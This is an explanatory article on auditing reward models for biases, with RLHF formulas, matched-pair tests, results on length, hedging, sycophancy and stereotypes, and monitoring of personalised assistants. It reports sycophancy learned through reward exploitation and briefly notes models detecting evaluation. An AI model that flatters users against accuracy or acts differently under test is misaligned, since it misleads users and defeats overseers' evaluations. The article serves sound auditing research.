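# Auditing reward models for bias and monitoring AI behaviour across user profiles

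## Reward models, learned utilities and personalised assistants

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which is meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Developers of chat assistants use reward models to improve the language model that writes the answers, which the technical literature calls the policy. Training pushes the policy towards answers that score well, so the assistant can learn to behave in ways that reflect the reward model's faults. For example, a reward model that favours longer answers tends to produce a wordy assistant, and one that favours agreement with the user tends to produce a sycophantic assistant, which flatters or agrees even when this makes its answers less accurate. A reward bias is a consistent tendency to score answers higher or lower for a feature that should not count.

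Besides testing reward models for such biases, developers need to monitor assistants after release. Many assistants now keep notes on their users and adapt to them, so a fault can appear with only some users or only after months of use.

### From choices to scores

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and then learns to imitate example answers that people wrote. Imitation works poorly for qualities such as tone or politeness, which have no single correct answer to copy. People also find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore starts with an annotator who sees a prompt with two answers and picks one.

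Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at the model's last update, and advises the user to check a recent source. The annotator chose the second answer, which is more accurate but also longer and more cautious. The label doesn't show which of these properties led to the choice, and a reward model trained on many such labels may learn to favour all three.

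The most common kind of reward model gets from labels to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a person prefers answer 1 depends only on how far its reward exceeds that of answer 2. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives 62%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

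Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build a reward model. Engineers take a pretrained language model, add a small layer that outputs a single score, and run both answers of each labelled pair through the model. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is an answer's score. The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, usually in a single pass through the data because further passes risk overfitting.

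The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so a raw reward means nothing on its own. Different reward models also use different scales. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token (a word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Over the tokens that the models shared, the average score ranged from about −30 for one model to about 17 for another, and the variance ranged from less than 0.001 to about 12. A gap of half a point can therefore be large for one reward model but trivial for another. An auditor has to compare answers to the same prompt and judge the gap relative to the spread of that model's scores.

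### How the score shapes the answers

In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If nothing held the policy back, it could move far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the scorer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. The policy maximises

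average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and β sets how heavily the penalty weighs. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

new probability of y = original probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. The formula follows from rewriting the objective for each prompt as a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and the distribution on the right-hand side. That divergence is zero only when the two are the same.

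Optimisation can turn a mild preference among annotators into near-uniform behaviour by the policy. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher because it opens with a compliment. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap corresponds to annotators choosing the complimentary answer 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of the complimentary answer against the plain one by exp(0.5 / 0.1) = exp(5), or about 148. A policy that initially gave the two answers equally often would end up giving the complimentary one 99.3% of the time.

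The outcome depends heavily on β. The table is for a policy that opened 1% of its answers with a compliment, with everything equal except the half-point difference.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the compliment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | about 22,000 | 99.6% |

These are end points, and a training run that stops early moves the policy only part of the way to them. The size of the rewards also matters. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still lead to different policies. An auditor who records only which answer wins will miss this difference.

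Best-of-N is a simpler use of the score that needs no training. The policy produces N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest reward. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. He reports that successful implementations typically generate 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

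Best-of-N stays closer to the starting model than strong reinforcement learning does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) bounds its KL divergence by log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16. The starting model produces all N candidates, so the reward model can select a rare fault only if it appears among them. If 1% of the starting model's answers open with a compliment, about 15% of batches of 16 contain at least one such answer, so at most about 15% of selected answers can open with a compliment, however strongly the reward model favours them. With 100 candidates, the maximum rises to 63%.

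### Three things called learned utilities

Economists use "utility" to mean a number that ranks outcomes by how much someone wants them. Researchers on language models apply "learned utility" to three different objects, and a test designed for one must be adapted before it is used on the others.

An explicit reward model scores answers to prompts. People's choices shape it, and it then steers training. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues show that DPO still has an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so an auditor with access to the probabilities from both the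 trained and original models can recover the difference in reward.

A reward conditioned on a user takes a description of the person who will read the answer as an extra input. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) adopts a design in which training fits a small set of scoring functions shared by all annotators and a set of non-negative weights for each annotator. Each annotator's reward is the weighted sum of those functions. PAL, one of the methods compared in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), represents each user as a mixture of a few learned preference types. Developers could train a separate policy on each user's reward, but *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) also lists options that need less compute, including best-of-N, where the user's reward model picks the best of several answers from one shared policy.

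When users have personal weights, the size of a bias depends on the user. Suppose one of the shared scoring functions ignores flattery and another adds 1.0 for it. Flattery then earns 0.1 for a user whose weight on the second function is 0.1, and 0.8 for a user whose weight is 0.8. With β at 0.1, the odds of a flattering answer rise by a factor of 2.7 for the first user and nearly 3,000 for the second. An auditor who averaged the two would report an advantage of 0.45, which describes neither user. A user may also sincerely want warmth, and somebody has to decide whether warmth is then a preference to serve or a feature that should not count, because measurement cannot settle this. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target (an average person, a subgroup, an individual or some robust combination) as the central statistical problem here. Benchmarks have started to take the user into account.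 *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for example, tests reward models with a user's interaction history and stated preferences as part of the input.

A utility function can also be fitted to a language model's own choices. Researchers offer the model pairs of outcomes, record which it picks, and find the numbers that best predict those picks. The language model takes the place of the person whose choices would train a reward model. The fitted function describes a policy that already exists, and it need not have been used in training. A lopsided ranking is therefore evidence about how the model chooses under the questions put to it, but does not by itself show that any reward model contained the same ranking.

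### Where bias enters

Bias can reach a reward model by at least four routes. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model which treats them as one person can misestimate the reward. Lambert lists biases in preference data towards long answers, certain formatting and opening words that make a good impression. Bias can also come from the pretrained base model. Christian and colleagues found that the choice of base model helped explain how reward models ranked words, even after allowing for the reward models' benchmark standing. Finally, feedback from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up ratings, favours answers that please them as they read, and OpenAI counted it among the likely causes of the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

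### What a user profile contains

A user profile is what a system knows or assumes about the person it is answering. ChatGPT, for example, can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected applications such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. In custom instructions, users write what they want the assistant to know and how it should respond. These instructions apply to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026). Users can also adjust the assistant's warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and use of emoji.

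Much of this changes without any action by the user. The newer form of memory continually updates a summary of what seems relevant, and the system chooses which of the available material to use for each response. Remembered details such as a location can affect more than tone, as they may change the assistant's web search queries. Users can see some of the sources behind a response, but OpenAI cautions that the display may omit some of the factors that shaped it.

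The policy receives profile settings and memory as additional input. When two people ask the same question, the same network sees different text around it and produces a different distribution of possible answers for each person. If ChatGPT's four personality settings had only three levels each, they would make 81 combinations, before counting memory. In this sense, one model with many profiles behaves like many systems. A fault that occurs in 2% of conversations overall might occur at that rate for every user, or in 20% of conversations for a tenth of users and never for the rest. A stateless test, which sends each prompt with no profile or earlier conversation, examines only one of these systems. Experiments are needed to measure how much the others differ from it.

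### Audits and monitoring

An audit tests a model at one time, on inputs the auditor chooses. This control lets the auditor change one feature while holding everything else fixed, and so attribute any change in the score to that feature. The auditor can also test situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for, and can do both before release. Another team can repeat the test to check the result.

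An audit's inputs limit what it can establish. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after subtracting a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. This correction would have passed a check on length alone. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed only on a fixed audit set can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere. They recommend also testing optimised outputs, which are the answers a policy gives after training or selection against the corrected reward.

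Monitoring is repeated observation of a system in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it broadly as any type of measurement after a system has gone into at least partial operation. Testing before release cannot replace monitoring, they argue, because laboratory conditions leave out the variety of real use, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Monitoring can estimate prevalence, the share of conversations or users in which a behaviour occurs. It can also reveal drift, a change in the system's behaviour over time, and problems that nobody thought to test for. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues judged that best practices, validated methods and even common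 terms for monitoring were only beginning to form.

Monitoring an assistant in use lacks the control over prompts and profiles that an audit has. If flattery rises from 2% to 3% of conversations in a month, the developer may have changed the policy, users' memory summaries may have grown, or more people may have started asking for opinions on their own writing, and the count would be the same in each case. To find out whether the policy changed, an investigator can run an audit that sends the same prompts, with the same profiles attached, to the old and new versions.

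## Measuring a suspected bias with matched pairs

An audit of a reward model often starts from a suspicion, for example that the model gives extra reward to answers that open with a compliment. Comparing the average reward of complimentary answers with that of plain ones would be a poor test, because the two groups may also differ in length, in accuracy or in the questions they answer. A matched pair removes most of these other explanations. It consists of two answers to the same prompt that are as alike as possible except for the feature under test. (Tests for social bias often vary the prompt instead, for example its dialect.)

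The auditor first states what the reward should ignore, then writes the pairs, scores them, and computes the average difference with its margin of error. The auditor then checks whether people share the preference.

### Stating the norm

A norm specifies which features the reward should ignore, and when. A reward model should not ignore length everywhere, for example, because some requests call for a long answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which two methods of suppressing length preference more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. For maths questions, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower norm that length alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one.

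Their norm for hedged answers, which open with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", is an ordering. A reward model that is competent at the task should rank a correct answer first, then the same answer hedged, then a wrong answer hedged, and last a wrong answer stated outright:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

Under this rule, hedging should lower the reward for a correct answer and raise it for a wrong one, so a single average over all answers can mislead. Suppose a reward model subtracts 1 point for hedging a correct answer and adds 1 point for hedging a wrong one. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the average effect of hedging is zero. A model that did the reverse would also average zero, although it breaks the rule. If 80% of the answers were correct, the first model would average −0.6 and look biased against hedging even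 though it follows the rule. The auditor therefore needs to choose the rule before building the test, because it determines how to divide the pairs. An auditor who chooses the rule after seeing the scores can also label almost any gap a bias or a virtue.

### Making and scoring the pairs

Some features can be added with a fixed template. Fein and colleagues put the same hedging phrase in front of answers and changed nothing else. Flattery, jargon and vagueness can't be added with a template, so auditors usually ask a language model to rewrite an existing answer. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) told the rewriting model to make only minimal, targeted changes and to keep the original's length, style, tone and even its mistakes, unless the new feature required otherwise.

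The auditor then scores both answers with the reward model and computes the bias strength:

bias strength = average of [r(x, answer with the feature) − r(x, answer without it)],

where x is the prompt. If some prompts have several pairs, the auditor averages within each prompt first, so that no prompt counts more than the others. The table shows five invented pairs that test for a preference for opening compliments. In the last column, three people have voted on each pair.

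| Pair | Reward, plain | Reward, with compliment | Difference | Majority of people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | +0.8 | plain |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | compliment |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 | plain |
| 4 | −1.2 | −0.3 | +0.9 | plain |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | +0.7 | plain |

The five differences add up to 2.5, so their average, the bias strength, is 0.5. Their standard deviation is 0.45, and dividing it by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 0.20. With only five pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side, from −0.06 to 1.06. It includes zero, so these pairs alone don't establish a bias. Fifty pairs with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to between 0.37 and 0.63.

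The auditor then compares the half-point difference with the spread of the reward model's scores. If its scores for ordinary answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 2, the compliment raises the score by a quarter of a standard deviation.

The last step is to check whether people like the feature too. In the example, the reward model prefers the response with the compliment in four of the five pairs, while most people prefer it in only one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) calls the model's rate, here 80%, the skew. The paper's miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree. Here they disagree on pairs 1, 4 and 5, so the rate is 60%.

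A strong preference is not a bias if people share it for good reason. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose answers formatted as lists over plain prose in 89.5% of pairs, but the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs. For vague answers and for jargon, they disagreed in more than 50%. Wang and colleagues define a feature as a bias only if its bias strength is above zero and a judge model, a language model that stands in for a human, prefers it less than half the time, with ties counting as half.

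An average can also hide variation between prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports the share of prompts on which answers that agree with a user's misconception get a higher average reward than answers that correct it. This share matters because reinforcement learning and best-of-N both choose among answers to the same prompt. If the reward favours agreement by 1 point on 40% of prompts and correction by 1 point on the rest, the overall bias strength is −0.2, but training would push the policy towards sycophancy on the 40%.

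### What the tests found in five reward models

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Fein and colleagues tested five open reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which applies one training pipeline to different base models. One comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model from 2023 built on the DeBERTa network. The last column of the table gives their scores on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark.

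| Reward model | Correct answer chosen when concise | Correct answer chosen when verbose | Points of accuracy lost to hedging | Agreement with a user's wrong answer | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% | 26.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% | 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% | 79.8% |
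| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% | 89.4% |

The length test used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one wrong attempt, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same model then padded the correct attempts to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or padded. DeBERTa chose the concise correct answers no more often than chance but the padded ones 84% of the time, which is the familiar bias towards length. The four newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded, and the AllenAI model's rate fell by 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such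 efforts can create the opposite bias.

A simple correlation would have hidden this. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, reward rose with length for all five models, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. Those figures pool many prompts and mix length with quality, whereas the maths test holds the question and correctness fixed. The maths test is also imperfect, because the small model that padded the explanations may have made them clumsier as well as longer. When the researchers scored 64 ordinary attempts at the same problem, the newer models' rewards were almost unrelated to length, so the penalty may matter mostly for answers much longer than the policy usually writes.

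To test hedging, the researchers used multiple-choice questions from four collections covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, then repeated the test with only the correct answer hedged. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. Under the norm, a wrong answer should get a higher reward when it is hedged, but Skywork-Llama-8B gave the hedged version the higher reward in only 2.4% of cases on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The AllenAI model was an exception on one collection, where it favoured the hedged version 63% of the time. The penalty for hedging did not depend much on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct form of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly, and 98.6%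 of the time when it had not.

To test for position effects, the researchers placed the correct option in each position from A to D and recorded accuracy. They report deviations of 2 to 28% across positions. The largest was DeBERTa's on maths questions, where it strongly favoured the last option. The newer models tended to favour the first option over the last. The effect varied greatly with the material. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on maths differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct answer was listed first or last, but its accuracy on a collection of reasoning tasks did not differ.

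For the sycophancy test, the researchers kept only questions on which the reward model had given the correct option the highest reward. This excluded cases where deferring to the user might be reasonable. They then added a line in which the user suggested an answer. The reward models preferred agreement in 24 to 63% of cases when the suggestion was wrong, and in 60 to nearly 100% when it was right. The AllenAI model preferred agreement for almost every correct suggestion and 58% of wrong ones, while the rates for Skywork-Qwen-8B were 96% and 24%. DeBERTa preferred agreement about 60% of the time whether the suggestion was right or wrong, so its rewards barely depended on whether the suggestion was correct.

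The fifth measurement tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, the researchers calculated how probable each answer was under one language model compared with the median of nine others, and correlated the result with the reward. Average absolute correlations across ten language models were only 0.08 to 0.12, but some individual correlations were larger. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Fein and colleagues interpret this as style contaminating the reward. The evidence is weaker than for the other biases because this measurement did not use matched pairs. If answers that resemble Qwen2.5's writing also tend to be better, an unbiased reward model would show a positive correlation too.

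### Errors in the test and their remedies

A rewrite often changes more than the auditor asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a feature that should have had no effect on the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors to the reviews that started with a vowel, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it started with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, which an auditor could mistake for a 2-point penalty for starting with a vowel.

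To correct for this, they rewrote the review a second time. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that starts with a vowel, and this version also scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is therefore zero, which is the right answer. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as they added more errors, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted away from it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice each cost only about $60.

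The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions, and that those changes affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. A rewriter that lengthens an answer when adding jargon and shortens it when removing jargon violates the first assumption, and the effect of length would remain in the result. An auditor can check for this by comparing the lengths of the two versions. Wang and colleagues also used rewriting models from three companies, since an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from the quirks of one rewriter. They then gave a language model pairs without naming the feature and asked it what differed, and it nearly always identified the intended feature.

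A judge model can share the bias under test. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models acting as judges preferred sycophantic answers about 75 to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time. A reward model that chose sycophantic answers in 80% of pairs would seem unbiased when compared with such a judge. Those judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but an auditor can't assume so. The auditor can check the judge against human votes on a sample of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 pairs per feature with three votes each, which is enough to estimate a preference rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. People have biases too, including one towards longer answers. Where a question has a checkable answer, the auditor can do without a judge, as Fein and colleagues did.

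The choice of prompts can hide a bias or make it look more general than it is. If a reward model adds 1 point for lists only when users ask for instructions, and such requests make up 10% of a broad test set, the overall bias strength is just 0.1. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in Skywork-Llama-8B, which strongly favoured lists for how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of prompts. Testing only how-to questions would have wrongly suggested that the model favoured lists in general. The auditor should therefore sample several kinds of request and report a bias strength for each. An overall figure is useful if it weights each kind by its share of real use.

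When an auditor tests many features on many kinds of prompt, some will look biased by chance. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level and no real bias anywhere, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. The count has to include every test the auditor ran, not only the promising ones. The correction makes small but real biases easier to miss, so the auditor needs more pairs. The auditor can also repeat the surviving tests on prompts not used in the first round. Wang and colleagues did this with 17 candidate biases from an automated search, and 10 held up for both the reward model and the judge.

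### Why a high benchmark score does not rule out a bias

Developers often choose reward models by their scores on general ranking benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), one of the best known, contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five, the reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones and gets credit if the right answer scores highest, so guessing would give 25%.

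This kind of score records which answer wins and ignores the margin. Suppose a reward model scores correct answers 3 points above wrong ones and deducts 1 point for hedging. A hedged correct answer still beats a direct wrong one by 2 points, so the bias doesn't affect the benchmark score. But during training, the policy also produces hedged and direct versions of the same correct answer, and the reward model favours the direct version by the full point. A bias can even raise a benchmark score if the correct answers in the test happen to have the favoured feature more often than the wrong ones.

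The area where questions have several good answers comes closer to a bias test. One question is "Name a color of the rainbow", and the score depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. But the area has only 102 prompts, and it is meant to compare different correct answers rather than the same answer with and without a compliment or a hedge.

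The results from Fein and colleagues support this. Of their five models, Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest RewardBench 2 score but the second-largest loss from hedging, while DeBERTa scored close to guessing and had the smallest loss. When the researchers applied a correction that reduced the average hedging loss from more than 20 points of accuracy to about zero, the average RewardBench 2 score stayed at 70.1%.

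General benchmarks also predict only imperfectly how an assistant will perform after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues report that their newer benchmark predicts best-of-N performance well, but they warn against choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning by score alone. In their experiments, results could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

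## Testing for social bias and value bias

General benchmarks also show little about how a reward model treats different groups of people, or which values it favours. Auditors can still use matched pairs, which now differ in a dialect, a pronoun or a stereotype. The correct behaviour is harder to define, however. Few people would defend a reward model that scores a wrong answer higher because of a compliment, but they disagree about whether it should treat all groups identically or adapt to each one. Each test below is based on its own answer to that question.

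### Dialects and groups of writers

The most direct test changes a text's dialect and keeps its content. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this with African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used rule-based software to translate the prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer in 1,843 examples from the original RewardBench into AAL. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

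They then measured how often 17 reward models gave the chosen answer the higher score. All 17 were less accurate in AAL, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. On the PIN question, one reward model preferred a refusal in the original version but an answer that gave out a PIN in the AAL version. When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English than to the same answers in AAL. The average difference ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

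The translations are a weak point. AAL-speaking students had rated the naturalness of the pronunciation rules at only 3 out of 5, and one translated answer spelled "upload" as "uploat". A reward model might score such text lower because of the odd spelling rather than the dialect. The accuracy test is less affected because both answers in a pair contain the same kinds of change. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. Nine reward models gave higher scores to the AAL versions, six to the mainstream versions, and two showed no significant difference. Most of these texts came from social media and had no prompt, so they don't settle the question either. An auditor could add a control version with the same number of respellings, none of them from any dialect.

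Testing with translated pairs assumes that everyone asks the same questions. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for groups that ask about different things, treating academic fields as occupational groups. Song and colleagues collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Eight reward models then scored each abstract as the answer to a request to write an abstract for that title. Because experts had written all the abstracts, Song and colleagues reasoned that a fair reward model should give every field the same average score. Every reward model gave significantly different scores to at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of fields.

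These gaps are hard to interpret. The abstracts may differ in quality or style between fields. The comparison is also between scores for different prompts, and a constant difference between prompts affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Such a difference would matter if a developer applied one cut-off to all prompts, for example by discarding training examples that score below 2.

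Song and colleagues also conclude that the reward models with the best benchmark results are fairer, but this conclusion depends on how they measure the gap between fields. They divide the largest difference between fields by the model's average reward, which has an arbitrary zero point. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9%. One reward model had a gap of −112% because its average reward was negative. The F-statistic, which compares the differences between fields with the variation inside them, doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount. By that measure, Nemotron-4-340B, which ranked first on RewardBench, had the second-largest disparity of the eight models.

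### Opinions and stereotypes

Reward models can also favour the opinions of some groups over those of others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with people who had answered surveys by the Pew Research Center. The data covered 493 multiple-choice questions and 60 demographic groups. Elle scored each option as an answer to its question and converted the rewards into shares, so that an option with reward r received a share proportional to exp(r). The alignment between a reward model and a group is then the average over questions of

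1 − (distance between the two sets of shares) / (largest possible distance).

For ordered options, the distance is the average number of steps along the scale that people would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other. Suppose the options are agree, neutral and disagree, the reward model's shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the group's are 30%, 30% and 40%. Moving 20% of people two steps, from agree to disagree, makes the shares match, so the distance is 0.4. The largest possible distance is 2, so the alignment is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8.

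The level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, where Elle used a different distance measure because the options have no order, alignment with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The ranking of groups by alignment in the Pew data was more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between reward models. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

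Part of this result may come from the conversion to shares. A reward difference of 0.2 between two options gives shares of 55% and 45%, but if another reward model uses a scale ten times larger, the same preference gives 88% and 12%. A reward model with a narrow range of scores will therefore produce nearly even shares and seem closest to groups whose members are divided. Rescaling each model's rewards to a common spread before the comparison would reduce this problem.

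Tests for stereotypes, unlike opinion surveys, usually have correct answers. Elle tested seven reward models on BBQ, a collection of questions such as which of two people probably committed a crime. Each question has two versions. One gives too little information, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other supplies the missing fact, so a reward model that always preferred "unknown" would get it wrong. One of the seven models never gave "unknown" the highest reward, while two others tended to favour it.

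In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) turned five existing social datasets into preference pairs. They tested 27 models, including some policies trained with DPO, and examined five strong reward models in detail. Those five chose a safe answer over an unsafe one in 84 to 92% of pairs, and an action that follows a social norm over one that breaks it in 88 to 95%.

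Their results on stereotypes were less reassuring. StereoSet, which Elle also used, pairs a short context with two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. A reward model unaffected by stereotypes would favour each kind about half the time. The table shows the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, converted from log-odds to percentages.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Continuation against the stereotype preferred |
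|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite preferences cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred the reverse. The religion figure is uncertain because it is based on only 78 pairs.

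Tests for gender bias can also give conflicting results. Winogender contains sentences about occupations that differ only in a pronoun. A reward model called ArmoRM scored the female version higher about as often as the male version, but on StereoSet it scored the gender stereotype higher in two-thirds of pairs. This may be because the tests measure different things. A reward model that scored "she" higher for nurses and "he" higher for engineers would show no overall preference for either pronoun. An auditor therefore needs results for each occupation as well as the total.

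Correcting for stereotypes can lead a reward model to prefer irrelevant text. StereoSet includes a third continuation that is irrelevant to the context. Four of the five reward models preferred the relevant but stereotyped sentence to the irrelevant one in 87 to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly, preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56%. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, that figure fell to 13%, but InternLM2-7B no longer favoured the sentences that went against stereotypes.

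Prompt wording had an even larger effect on a test of everyday moral judgement. On properly matched pairs, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter reward model rose from 39% to nearly 100% when the prompt explained the task. With the original wording, the model could have appeared to prefer wrongdoing. Auditors who convert an existing dataset should try at least two wordings before attributing a low score to the model's values.

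Ghazaryan and Dönmez also compared their results with RewardBench scores for 24 models. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to be more accurate on the datasets that have correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.80) and better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes (0.56 and 0.52). The correlation for gender stereotypes was −0.37 and not statistically significant. The associations for race and religion disappeared when they compared models within the same base-model family, so the choice of base model predicted the avoidance of these stereotypes better than the benchmark did.

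### Values inherited from the base model

All the tests so far depend on somebody choosing the answers to score. In 2025, Christian and colleagues removed that choice for very short answers by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a reply to the "greatest thing ever" question. A Gemma-based reward model has about 256,000 tokens and a Llama 3-based one about 128,000, so the scan is feasible for one token but not for long answers. Two reward models from the same developer gave noticeably different lists, with "LOVE" first for the Gemma-based one and "freedom" first for the Llama-based one.

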